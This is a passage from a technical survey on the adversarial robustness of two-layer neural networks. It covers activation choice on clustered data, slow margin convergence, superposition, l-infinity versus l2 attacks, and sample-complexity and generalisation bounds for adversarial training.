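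The change affects which directions the neurons learn. Early in training from small weights, the pull of a sample on an active neuron is proportional to p·cos^(p−1), where cos is the cosine of the angle between them. If a neuron has a cosine of 0.6 with one centre and 0.3 with another, the two centres pull equally for p = 1, so the neuron moves towards an average. For p = 3, the first centre pulls four times as hard. For a training set containing only the centres, Min and Vidal prove that positive neurons close to the class average stay close to it in this phase if p = 1, and that neurons that start away from the average do not approach it if p is at least 3.

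It also removes the benefit of spreading an attack over many centres. Consider the network Σⱼ yⱼ max(0, μⱼ·x)^p, with one centre per neuron and no biases. With a perturbation of length L√d, an attacker can add a fraction L/√m of each of m negative centres. In units where a neuron's response at its own centre is 1, the total response of these m neurons is

m · (L/√m)^p = L^p · m^(1−p/2).

This grows with m for p = 1, does not depend on m for p = 2, and shrinks for p = 3. For p ≥ 2, the attacker's best strategy is to move towards a single negative centre, and a successful perturbation must have length at least √(d/2). Min and Vidal prove that nearly the same radius holds for noisy inputs when the noise is small enough.

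In 2024 they conjectured, but did not prove, that gradient flow finds this network. They tested the conjecture on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, using 2,000 neurons. With p = 1 the trained network learned the two class averages, and with p = 3 it learned all ten cluster centres. The p = 3 network was much more robust to l2 PGD attacks.

In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) proved the conjecture for p > 2 with squared loss, equal numbers of samples from each cluster and sufficiently small noise. The trained network comes close to withstanding every perturbation of length √(d/2). No classifier can do better while remaining accurate on both classes.

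The proof requires tiny starting weights, with a scale of order σ^(8k). For k = 10 clusters and σ = 0.1, this is 10⁻⁸⁰, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each neuron must also start clearly closer to one centre of its class than to the others, which random weights in high dimensions fail to do. Min and Vidal report that training from random weights still produced the robust network in their experiments.

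Extra width can help here, because every centre needs a neuron that starts closer to it than to the other centres in its class. With ten clusters in two equal classes and neurons that start with random directions and output signs, covering every centre takes about 30 neurons on average. But extra width does not replace the change of activation. With 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a ReLU network of width 200 remained fragile, and increasing the depth to four layers did not make it robust.

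The explanation is less clear for real images. Min and Vidal trained networks of width 500 to tell odd from even MNIST digits and attacked them with an adaptive form of PGD in the l-infinity norm. Robust accuracy increased with p, and test accuracy without attacks also improved slightly for p above 1. But the neurons did not learn individual digits, and Min and Vidal suggest that the gain came from more varied hidden features.

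### Slow convergence with two neurons

Even when gradient descent heads towards the most robust network, it may approach it very slowly. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved this for the network

f(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂)

with two training points on a line, x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1. The robust margin is the shortest distance from a training point to the decision boundary, so the best possible margin is 1, with the boundary at zero. In one dimension, l2 and l-infinity perturbations are the same.

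Under the exponential loss, each neuron eventually becomes active on only one of the two points. The boundary then lies at

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights and is almost never zero. The denominator grows only logarithmically, because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the outputs grow. After t steps, the margin therefore falls short of 1 by an amount of order 1/ln(t). The theorem holds for almost all starting weights with a loss below 0.5 and for any fixed step size up to 0.5.

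If the numerator is 1, a gap of 0.01 requires a denominator of 100, so the step size times the number of steps must reach roughly e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. A gap of 0.1 requires only about e¹⁰, which is 440,000 steps at a step size of 0.05. Halving the gap roughly squares the number of steps, so a network can achieve most of the margin in a feasible time, but not the last part.

If the biases start at zero and the weights have the right signs, the boundary starts at exactly zero. Unequal weights then push it away early in training, and it returns only slowly. Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 trials with random starting weights and zero starting biases, and 2,368 reached a small training loss. Their formula gives a final numerator above 1 in about 10% of those runs, which matched the experiments.

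By contrast, on clustered data the limiting network is itself fragile, so training for longer cannot make it robust. Smorodinsky and colleagues expect equally slow convergence in larger networks, but their theorem covers only this two-neuron case.

### Superposition

A narrow hidden layer may also have too few dimensions to give each feature its own direction. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so features must share directions. Activating one feature then partly activates others, which is called interference. Negative biases can suppress this interference on ordinary inputs where few features are active, but an attacker can slightly activate many interfering features at once.

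Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that vulnerability to attack correlated closely with the number of features per hidden dimension in small networks under standard training. They were reluctant to conclude that superposition explains adversarial examples in practical networks, because other theories explain them without it.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, replicated this finding with a correlation of about 0.99 and then tested stronger attacks. Their network squeezes 100 input features into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct them:

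h = Wx, followed by x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b).

If all 100 features have length 1 in the hidden layer and spread evenly over its 20 dimensions, a perturbation of length ρ can change the input to one output neuron by up to ρ√(100/20), or about 2.2ρ. If each feature has its own dimension, the largest change is ρ. This network has a linear hidden layer and reconstructs its input, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about two-layer ReLU classifiers.

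Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition through sparsity, the probability that a feature is zero in a given input. Sparser features occur together less often, so the network can store more of them with little interference on ordinary data. Across 30 networks under standard training, vulnerability to l2 attacks generally rose with superposition. Vulnerability dipped where features shared dimensions in opposite pairs, and Gorton and Lewis do not explain why.

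They then used adversarial training, with equal weight on clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, it reduced both vulnerability and the measured number of features per dimension. Average interference between features was about twice as large in the standard networks as in the robust ones. But both measures also fall if training shrinks the weights in W without separating any features. The robust networks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted, so the amount of superposition cannot fully explain their robustness.

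*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links gradient-based attacks to interference, using synthetic toy models and public datasets.

The results on clusters show that neurons can share features even when there are far more neurons than features. Frei and colleagues' theorem holds at any width, so a network with thousands of neurons and only ten clusters still becomes sensitive to all ten centres at once. A wider layer can remove the interference caused by a shortage of dimensions, but it does not itself cause neurons to separate clusters that have the same label.

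Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet18 image networks trained without attacks and with l2 attacks of different sizes. On each network, they trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as sums of a few learned features. At a given sparsity, the reconstruction error was lower for the more robust networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. In the final stage, PGD attacks also activated 2.8 times as many of these features as clean images did. Both measures are indirect, and they could not change superposition itself in these networks, so they could not test how much of the fragility it causes.

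## What the l-infinity threat model changes

The theorems on clusters, like most of the earlier ones, concern l2 attacks, while Mądry and colleagues trained against l-infinity attacks. The difference is clearest for a linear classifier, because its worst perturbation has an exact formula.

### The worst perturbation of a linear score

A linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x, and its margin on an input with label y is y(w·x). A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ), a sum with one term per coordinate. In an l-infinity ball the attacker can set each coordinate separately, so the most harmful choice is δᵢ = −yε·sign(wᵢ), which costs ε|wᵢ| in coordinate i. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, write the worst margin as

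y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁.

On a linear score, PGD with sign steps moves every coordinate in the direction that increases the loss, so it finds the true worst case if it has enough steps to cross the l-infinity ball.

In an l2 ball of radius ρ, the attacker's best perturbation δ has length ρ and points directly against yw, which reduces the margin by ρ‖w‖₂. In both cases the reduction is the attack radius times the dual norm of the weights, since the dual of l-infinity is l1 and l2 is its own dual.

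Two weight vectors can have the same l2 length but very different l1 norms. In d = 3,072 dimensions, a sparse vector with a single nonzero entry, equal to 1, and a dense vector with every entry equal to 1/√d, or 0.018, both have l2 length 1. An l2 attack of a given size therefore lowers both margins by the same amount. Their l1 norms are 1 and 55.4, so an l-infinity attack with ε = 8/255 lowers the margin by 0.031 for the sparse vector and by 1.74 for the dense one. If both start with a margin of 1, the attack changes the dense classifier's prediction but not the sparse one's.

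Without an attack, dense classifiers are often more accurate because they add up weak evidence from many coordinates. Suppose every coordinate equals 0.05y plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The dense classifier then has an error of 0.3%, while a classifier that uses one coordinate has an error of 48%. But an l-infinity attack with ε = 0.05 removes the signal from every coordinate at once, so both classes have the same distribution and no classifier can beat chance.

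### The same bound for a two-layer network

A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input. An l-infinity attack therefore changes neuron r's output by at most ε‖wᵣ‖₁, and the whole network's by at most

ε Σᵣ |aᵣ| ‖wᵣ‖₁.

If y·f(x) is larger than this, the network is robust at x. For an l2 attack, ρ replaces ε and the l2 norm replaces the l1 norm.

The bound is exact for a single neuron that stays active throughout the ball. It is loose when a neuron is inactive in part of the ball, as in the two-neuron example f(x) = max(0, x₁) − max(0, 3x₂) at (1, −0.2) with ε = 0.5. The bound on the fall in output is 0.5 × (1 + 3) = 2, but the largest possible fall is 1.4, because the second neuron's input must rise from −0.6 to zero before its output changes. If the coefficient 3 is reduced to 1, the bound is 1 and the largest possible fall is 0.8. The output at this input is 1, so the network is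 robust there, but the bound guarantees only that the output stays at or above zero, which is just short of proving robustness.

The bound is also loose when many neurons partly cancel. An example is a network of m neurons with output weights 1/m, hidden weights ±1/√d with random signs, and biases large enough to keep every neuron active. The bound is ε√d at any width. But the network is linear in the ball, and its overall weights are an average of m random vectors, so the largest possible change in output is only about 0.8ε√(d/m), where 0.8 is the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian. For d = 3,072, m = 1,000 and ε = 8/255, the bound is 1.74 and the true value is about 0.044. A large bound is therefore not evidence that a wide network is fragile.

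### One sample for accuracy, more for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked how many samples l-infinity robustness takes when the learner may use any classifier at all. In their Gaussian model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yθ* + σg.

Here g is standard Gaussian noise and θ* is an unknown vector with Euclidean norm √d, so its entries typically have size 1. The noise level σ is a small constant times d^(1/4).

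One sample is enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner sets w = y₁x₁, which equals θ* plus noise. On a new input, the average margin is about d and its random variation is about σ²√d, which is also proportional to d. If the constant in σ is small enough, the error stays below 1% in any high dimension. For d = 3,072, σ = 4.8 gives an error of about 0.9%, although the noise in each coordinate is nearly five times the signal.

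Robustness takes more samples because noise in w raises its l1 norm without raising the margin. Averaging yᵢxᵢ over n samples reduces the noise in each coordinate of w to σ/√n. The margin is still about d, but the attack reduces it by ε‖w‖₁, or about 0.8εdσ/√n as long as noise dominates. The margin exceeds this reduction only if n is at least of order ε²σ², which is ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many samples suffice for ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼, and that one suffices for smaller ε.

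They also prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. If

n ≤ c·ε²√d / log d

for a certain constant c, the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is almost as bad as guessing.

In the proof, θ* is drawn from a standard Gaussian. The best estimate of θ* from the n samples is μ, the average of yᵢxᵢ multiplied by n/(σ² + n). Given the samples, new positive and negative inputs are Gaussian with centres μ and −μ and the same spread. If no coordinate of μ exceeds ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract μ from every positive input and add it to every negative one. The two classes then have the same distribution, so every classifier has an expected error of at least one half. The coordinates of μ have standard deviation √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest is about √(2 log d) times that, which stays below ε until n reaches order ε²σ²/log d.

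Since the classifier can be a two-layer network of any width, extra neurons cannot make up for missing samples in this model. The attack uses one fixed perturbation for each class, regardless of the network.

The gap is small at the dimension of CIFAR-10. With d = 3,072, σ = 4.8 and ε = ¼, the proof's constants give a lower bound of 0.02 samples, and the bound exceeds one sample only when d is above about 28 million. By direct calculation, the averaging classifier has a robust error of 48% with one sample and less than 1% with five. The underlying inequality is more informative for a stronger attack. At ε = 1, a learner who knew θ* could reach a robust error of about 1%, but with one sample every method has an expected robust error of at least 49%. This lower bound on error drops to about 15% with two samples and is close to zero with three. The theorem therefore describes how the sample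 requirement grows with dimension, but is of little use for estimating how many images CIFAR-10 training needs.

Schmidt and colleagues say the bound might not apply to real images if the noise is smaller than the model assumes, or if the learner has prior information about θ*, for example through a convolutional architecture. A fully connected two-layer network has no such information built in.

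They also trained convolutional networks with PGD on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. Reaching a given accuracy took many more training samples under an l-infinity attack than without one. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

### Binary inputs and thresholding

The second model of Schmidt and colleagues has a similar sample requirement to the first for ordinary accuracy but a very different one for robustness. In this Bernoulli model, every coordinate of θ* and of the input is +1 or −1. Coordinate i of the input equals yθ*ᵢ with probability ½ + τ, where τ is of order d^(−1/4). For d = 3,072 and τ = 0.166, each coordinate agrees with yθ*ᵢ about two-thirds of the time, which is enough for a single sample to give an ordinary error below 1%.

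Even the linear classifier with w = θ* fails once ε exceeds about 2τ, or 0.33, because its average margin is 2τd and the attack reduces that margin by εd. Schmidt and colleagues prove that every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6 once ε exceeds 3τ. For smaller ε, the number of samples linear classifiers need is at least of order ε²d/log d, or √d/log d when ε is proportional to τ. At d = 3,072, the constants again make this bound less than one sample.

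A nonlinear thresholding step removes the gap by replacing each coordinate with +1 if it is at least zero and with −1 otherwise. An attack with ε < 1 cannot change the sign of a coordinate that starts at +1 or −1, so thresholding recovers the original input exactly. The classifier learned from one sample then has the same error with and without the attack.

A two-layer ReLU network can carry out this step. For any t up to 1 − ε, the function

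[max(0, z + t) − max(0, z − t)]/t − 1

is +1 for z ≥ t and −1 for z ≤ −t. Two neurons per coordinate and one neuron with a constant output are enough, which makes 2d + 1 = 6,145 neurons for d = 3,072. This width depends on the number of coordinates and not on the number of samples, and each neuron has to respond to a single coordinate. The general bound on the change in output is useless for this network. With ε = 0.6 and t = 0.4 it allows a change of 3‖w‖₁, where w is the linear classifier applied after thresholding, but no attack in the ball changes the output at all.

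Schmidt and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white, by replacing the first convolutional layer with fixed thresholding filters. The networks then needed far fewer samples to reach the same robust accuracy. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where most pixels have intermediate values. High robust accuracy on MNIST is therefore weak evidence about l-infinity robustness on other images.

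### The dimension factor for linear classifiers

The two models above assume a particular distribution. Yin and colleagues instead bound the gap between robust training and test loss for any distribution, using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random signs:

R = (1/n)·E[ max over h of Σᵢ sᵢ h(xᵢ, yᵢ) ],

where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For a bounded loss, the gap is, with high probability, at most a multiple of R plus a term of order 1/√n, for every function in the class at once.

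Let the class contain all linear classifiers with ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, and let h be the worst margin, y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁. The attack adds −ε‖w‖₁·Σᵢ sᵢ to the sum. The random signs add up to about √n in size, and the largest l1 norm in the class is W·d^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. So the attack raises R by at most

εW·d^(1/q)/√n.

Yin and colleagues also prove that R is at least a constant fraction of this amount and never smaller than without an attack. The factor is √d under an l2 bound on the weights and 1 under an l1 bound, where q = ∞.

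For d = 3,072, ε = 8/255 and W = 10, reducing the attack term to 0.01 takes about three million samples under the l2 bound, but only 984 under the l1 bound. The l1 bound requires fewer samples because it excludes dense classifiers. A dense classifier with an l2 norm of 10 has an l1 norm of 554, and raising the l1 limit to 554 to include it raises the requirement back to about three million. An l1 bound therefore helps only if some classifier with a small l1 norm is also accurate.

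However, Yin and colleagues cite a result of Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal that the VC dimension of linear classifiers, another measure of capacity, does not increase under attack. Rademacher complexity accounts for the size of the weights and can give tighter bounds, but both measures concern the worst classifier in the class, which may not be the one that training finds.

Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST images under l-infinity attack. A stronger l1 penalty reduced the gap between robust training and test error. They then compared images of 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels, keeping each image's l2 length fixed, and the gap grew with the number of pixels. But quadrupling the number of pixels this way halves their values while ε stays the same. Spreading a classifier's weights over the new pixels then doubles its l1 norm, so the attack is effectively twice as strong. The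 experiment supports the factor ε√d, but does not show that higher resolution alone makes robustness harder.

For neural networks, they prove a lower bound on R that also contains √d. For networks with one hidden layer, they bound a surrogate loss, but *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that this does not bound the robust generalisation gap itself.

### Exact errors and the choice of penalty

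Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, derived the exact limit of a trained linear classifier's robust test error on Gaussian data as n and d grow in fixed proportion. They set the l-infinity radius to ε₀/√d. The true weights have length 1, so a good classifier's scores are of order 1, while the l1 norm of dense weights is of order √d. With a fixed radius, the attack could therefore shift scores by order √d, which would exceed the scores themselves as d grew.

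Suppose the two classes have centres θ* and −θ*, with θ* of length 1, and the noise has standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. A linear classifier then has a robust error of

Q( (w·θ* − ε₀‖w‖₁/√d) / ‖w‖₂ ),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds z. To find these three quantities after adversarial training, Taheri and colleagues substitute the exact worst margin into the loss, which turns the min-max problem into a single convex minimisation. A comparison theorem for Gaussian processes then replaces the d weights by eight numbers. Simulations with d = 200 matched the predictions closely.

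With the hinge loss, robust error fell steadily as the number of samples per dimension grew, without the peak that appears in regression, and approached the lowest error any classifier could achieve. The best training radius was usually larger than the test radius, particularly when samples were scarce. Adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy at moderate sample sizes but reduced it at very large ones. These curves cannot isolate the effect of width, because the number of parameters in a linear classifier equals the input dimension.

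Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, used similar methods to compare penalties on the weights. They added λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|^r to the adversarial training loss, tuned λ for each r, and assumed Gaussian inputs with labels from a noisy linear rule. Under l-infinity attack, r = 1 gave lower robust error than r = 2 when samples were scarce and the attack was strong. The advantage came from inputs that a classifier gets right until an attacker perturbs them. As samples per dimension approached zero, the share of such inputs vanished for r = 1 but not for r = 2 or r = 3.

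With one sample per dimension, the best r was 2 without an attack and fell smoothly towards 1 as the attack grew stronger. So the dual norm (r = 1) is the right penalty only for strong attacks, and for intermediate ones the best r lies between 1 and 2.

### What carries over from l2 theorems

Applying an l2 theorem to l-infinity attacks requires an l2 radius of ε√d, which is 1.74 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The l-infinity attacker can change each of the 3,072 colour values by only 3% of its range, but the theorem must also cover attacks that change three values from 0 to 1, because they fall within the l2 radius.

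In the Bernoulli model, a problem that is solvable under l-infinity attack can become impossible under an l2 attack of radius ε√d. With d = 3,072, τ = 0.166 and ε = 0.6, the thresholding network has an error below 1% under l-infinity attack. An l2 attacker with radius 0.6√d, or 33.3, can set about 2τd = 1,020 coordinates to zero, because that perturbation has an l2 length of about 32. If the attacker chooses them at random among the coordinates that agree with yθ*, both classes have the same distribution. No classifier of any width can then beat chance, so no l2 theorem at this radius could show that the thresholding network is robust to l-infinity attack.

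In the Gaussian model, by contrast, the conversion loses very little. The shift μ is spread over all coordinates, so an l2 attacker with radius ε√d can use it too, and the number of samples needed changes only by a factor of log d. How much the conversion loses depends on whether the harmful directions are dense or sparse.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem on sufficient width still holds, but in a weaker form, because the larger l2 radius makes its separation condition stricter. Lower bounds on width are easier to extend to l-infinity. The law of robustness also holds for the l-infinity Lipschitz constant, and Kim and colleagues directly proved one of their worst-case bounds for l-infinity.

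For fragility, the conversion goes the other way. An l2 attack of length ρ is also an l-infinity attack whose radius is its largest coordinate, which is between ρ/√d and ρ. Wang and colleagues' attack on lazy networks follows the gradient of a nearly random function. The gradient's entries are roughly Gaussian, so the largest is only about √(2 log d) times the typical one. The attack therefore remains small in l-infinity, and their conclusion still holds.

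Hassani and Javanmard found that adding random features can do harm under l2 attacks, but this is less certain under l-infinity attacks. If the trained function's gradient also has roughly Gaussian entries, an l-infinity attack of radius ρ/√d has about 80% of the effect of an l2 attack of radius ρ, which suggests a similar curve. But training against l-infinity attacks favours functions with a small l1 gradient norm and may lead to a different solution. Taheri and colleagues thought random features would be difficult to analyse exactly because the inner maximum has no closed form, and Vilucchio and colleagues left nonlinear models to future work.

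Averaged features are still less robust under l-infinity attack. For 100 clusters in 3,072 dimensions whose centres have random entries of ±1, the l-infinity perturbation needed to bring the output at a centre to zero is about 0.5 for the network with one neuron per cluster and about 0.125 for the averaged network. If each centre instead has a single nonzero coordinate of size √d, the values are 27.7 and 0.55. The network with one neuron per cluster therefore tolerates perturbations 4 times as large for dense centres and 50 times as large for sparse ones, compared with 5 times under l2 attack.

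## How many samples a two-layer network needs

Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound on the number of samples holds for every classifier, so it cannot show whether a wide network needs more samples than a narrow one. Upper bounds on the gap between robust training error and robust test error can. Some of these bounds cover every network whose weights stay below a given size, and most of them get looser as the network widens. Others are derived by analysing the training algorithm, and they do not get looser with width.

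### Why the inner maximisation is hard to handle

For a whole class of networks, the gap depends on the Rademacher complexity R, the ability of the class to match random signs. Choose a margin γ, and count a training sample as an error if some allowed perturbation brings y·f(x) below γ. With 99% probability, every network in the class satisfies

robust test error ≤ share of such training errors + 2R/γ + 3√(log 200/(2n)),

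where R is the complexity of the worst margins. For n = 50,000 the last term is 0.02, so the result depends on R/γ.

For an ordinary loss, one can bound R one layer at a time, because fixing the hidden weights also fixes each training sample's hidden features, and the output layer is then a linear classifier on those features. Under attack, the worst perturbation depends on both layers, so changing the output weights also changes the attacked input and its hidden features. Linear classifiers avoid this problem because their worst-case margin has an exact formula.

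### A surrogate for the worst case

Yin and colleagues replaced the inner maximum with an upper limit that is easier to compute. They used a semidefinite program, a convex problem over matrices, which Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had devised for ReLU networks with one hidden layer under l-infinity attack. Its value is a penalty to subtract from every training margin. Apart from a negligible term, the quantity that replaces 2R/γ is

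(60·log n·log(2·max(d, m))·X·S₁S₂·[(A₁/S₁)^(2/3) + (A₂/S₂)^(2/3)]^(3/2) + 2εA₁A₂) / (γ√n).

Here X is the root-mean-square length of the training inputs. S₁ and S₂ are upper bounds on the spectral norms of the hidden and output weight matrices, where a matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A₁ bounds the sum of the absolute values of the hidden weights, and A₂ bounds the sum of the lengths of the output weight vectors, with one vector per class.

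The width m appears directly only in a logarithm, but A₁ is a sum over all neurons and usually grows with width. At CIFAR-10's size, the bound is uninformative for any network. To reach the margin γ on a typical image, a network needs X·S₁S₂ ≥ γ/√2, and it always has A₁ ≥ S₁ and A₂ ≥ S₂. The expression is therefore at least 50, but an error rate cannot exceed 1.

The penalty is also the same for every sample, because it depends only on the weights. The repaired two-neuron network f(x) = max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) is robust at (1, −0.2) against perturbations of size 0.5. Its output there is 1 and the penalty is at least 1, so the surrogate counts this robust sample as an error. The theorem therefore bounds robust test error using a surrogate training error that can be much larger than the actual robust training error.

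### Bounds on the true robust loss

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, bounded the complexity of the true worst margin. Suppose the absolute output weights add up to at most A, each neuron's hidden weights have l1 norm at most V, and no input coordinate exceeds B. For a ReLU network without biases under l-infinity attack, their theorem gives

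R ≤ AV(B + ε)·(1 + √(3.6·d(m + 1)))/√n.

If the hidden weights have bounded l2 norm instead, the bound gains another factor of √d. The attack radius has little effect, since ε = 8/255 raises B + ε by only 3% when the maximum pixel value is 1. The bound grows like √m even if A and V stay fixed, so width has a large effect.

The output never exceeds AVB, so a network that reaches the margin γ on any training input has AVB ≥ γ. This inequality determines the smallest value the bound can take. The next table uses d = 3,072.

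| Neurons | Smallest value of 2R/γ under the bound, n = 50,000 | Samples needed to bring it below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 89,000 |
| 100 | 9.4 | 4.5 million |
| 1,000 | 30 | 44 million |

Even in the best case, the bound is vacuous with fewer than about 14 samples per hidden weight. The theorems on robust fitting by wide networks require far more weights than samples, so the bound is vacuous at the widths for which Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues guarantee a small training loss.

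Awasthi and colleagues also proved a version without the factor √(dm), but it excludes l-infinity attacks. The proof groups training samples by which neurons are on, off or exactly at their kink at the worst perturbation. C√P replaces √(dm), where P is the largest possible number of groups and C is the number of ways the class can group the sample. Under further assumptions, they bound P by m raised to a power of order 1/ρ², where ρ is the attack radius. P cannot exceed n, so with 100 neurons and 50,000 samples this bound on P helps only if the power is below 2.35. They give no comparable bound on C.

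*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (final version 2026) extends the analysis to any depth. Its proof compares two networks at the same perturbed input. If the first network has the larger worst-case loss at a sample, and x̄ is the perturbed input where that loss occurs, then the second network's loss at x̄ is at most its own worst-case loss. The two worst-case losses therefore differ by no more than the networks' ordinary losses at x̄ do.

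A grid of weights that approximates every network at every allowed input therefore also approximates each network's robust loss, even without a formula for the attack. But the grid has to cover each weight separately, so the logarithm of its size is proportional to the number of weights. This again puts √(dm) in the bound.

For two layers, the theorem of Awasthi and colleagues, in the form above, has a constant about 17 times smaller than the newer paper's, and neither result has a factor of √(log n). The newer paper describes its own result as strictly tighter because it lacks that factor. For 100 neurons and 50,000 samples, the newer bound on 2R/γ is at least 159.

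The factor √(dm) may come from the proof rather than from adversarial training. The paper's lower bound on R, which holds for some dataset and some activation function, has the same weight norms and the same factor 1/√n but does not depend on the width. The true dependence on width could lie anywhere between the two bounds.

### Removing the explicit width

*Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound on the true robust loss in which width and dimension appear directly only in logarithms. The proof covers the hidden weight matrices with averages of a few matrices that each have a single nonzero entry. The number of entries needed for a good approximation depends on the sum of the absolute weights, not on the number of weights. The approximation must hold at every input in the attack ball at once, so it holds at whichever one the attacker picks.

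Up to logarithms and constants, the bound has the same form as the first term of Yin and colleagues' expression. A₂ becomes the sum of the absolute output weights, and X becomes the greatest length of an attacked input. Its value depends strongly on how the weights are spread:

- If 100 neurons have dense random hidden weights, A₁/S₁ is about 3,750, and the bound is at least 17 for n = 50,000 before constants and logarithms.
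- If 1,000 neurons have such weights, A₁/S₁ rises to about 28,000, so the bound still grows with width.
- If each of 100 neurons reads a different single pixel with equal weight, the corresponding value is about 0.6, which omitted constants could easily push above 1.

So extra width worsens this bound unless the added neurons leave the ratios A/S about the same. The bound then depends more on what the neurons learn than on how many there are, but it is too loose to determine how much data CIFAR-10 needs.

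The attack adds at most ε√d to an input's Euclidean length. For a CIFAR-10 image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5, that is 1.74 on top of 27.7, or 6%. The bounds for ordinary and robust generalisation are therefore nearly equal at the same weights and margin, but the measured gaps are not. In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, a deep convolutional network (VGG-19) trained on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity adversarial training had an ordinary generalisation gap of 26.3 percentage points and a robust gap of 58.9. Smaller margins under attack could account for part of the difference.

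The same experiments found larger weight norms, relative to the margin, after adversarial training than after ordinary training. The paper attributes part of the poor generalisation to these norms, but its bounds for the VGG networks exceed 10⁹, so the evidence for this explanation is only a correlation. A small robust gap does not by itself show that a network is robust. VGG-19 had a robust gap of zero after ordinary training because PGD fooled it on every training and test image.

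### Stability and early stopping

A bound can be smaller if it covers only the networks that training reaches. Zhang, Wang and Arora (2024) compared two training runs on datasets that differ in one sample, in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks*. If the final weights are close, no single sample has much influence, and the network should perform about as well on a fresh sample as on a training sample.

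They fix the output weights at ±1/√m and train the hidden weights with the logistic loss. The attack may use any set of perturbations that includes zero, as long as it always comes within β of the worst-case loss. With learning rate η and T steps, the distance D between the two runs is at most of order

D ≈ η√T + √(βηT) + ηT/n.

The first term arises because a tiny difference in weights can send the attacks to different points, even on the samples that the datasets share. If the robust loss is convex, the resulting difference in gradients raises the squared distance between the weights by only about η² per step, or η²T in total. An inexact attack adds about ηβ per step, which gives the second term. The differing sample has weight 1/n in each update, which gives the third term.

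The robust loss is not convex, but its negative curvature is at most HC²/√m, where m is the width, H bounds the activation's second derivative and C bounds the input length. If m is at least of order (ηT)², this curvature changes the distance by only a constant factor over training. Widening the network further brings the loss closer to convex, so a network above this minimum width needs no more samples.

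The average robust test loss is then at most the average robust training loss divided by 1 − CD. With η = 0.001, T = 10,000, β = 0.001 and n = 50,000, the three terms in D are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.0002. If C and all hidden constants are 1, the test loss is at most 25% above the training loss. With 500 samples, this bound rises only to 28%, because the sample size affects only the smallest term.

The guarantee is useful only if training also reaches a low loss. At the best step, the robust training loss is at most

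L(W) + 2‖W − W⁰‖²/(ηT),

plus a term of order η, for any reference weights W. In the example ηT is 10, so a robust network at distance 1 from the start adds 0.2 to the limit. The theorem doesn't assume that such a network exists, and on hard data the training loss may simply stay high.

Stopping very early also reduces robustness. For inputs of length 1, each neuron moves at most ηT/√m from its starting weights. If ηT stays fixed as the network widens, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues proved that ReLU networks with independent Gaussian starting weights are fragile at this distance. Longer training can move neurons farther, and Zhang, Wang and Arora describe their result as going beyond the NTK regime. Their result requires ηT to be well below both √m and n.

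The limit on curvature excludes ReLU, and a smooth approximation only partly solves the problem because a closer approximation needs a wider network. The function log(1 + e^(kz))/k stays within 0.7/k of ReLU, but its second derivative reaches k/4. For k = 1,000 and ηT = 10, the width condition becomes roughly (250 × 10)², or about six million neurons.

Zhang, Wang and Arora also remove the term η√T by running gradient descent on a smoothed version of the robust loss, the Moreau envelope. The envelope's value at weights W is the minimum over U of L(U) + ‖U − W‖²/(2μ), where μ sets the amount of smoothing. This reduces the distance D to order ηT/n, or 0.0002 in the example. But each step requires solving a new robust training problem, so this is no longer ordinary PGD training.

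### Lazy training on a linear rule

Xing, Song and Cheng (2021) showed in *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* that the robust test loss approaches the best possible value, whereas stability bounds only the generalisation gap. Their inputs are Gaussian, the labels follow a linear rule with Gaussian noise, and the loss is squared error under l2 attack. They train only the hidden weights of a network with the usual 1/√m scaling.

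Xing and colleagues also change the attack. Near a point where the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is zero, the direction of the worst perturbation jumps and the training loss fluctuates. They therefore multiply the perturbation by g/√(g² + ξ²), where g is the length of that gradient and ξ is small. The attack keeps nearly its full strength where the gradient is large and shrinks toward zero as the gradient does.

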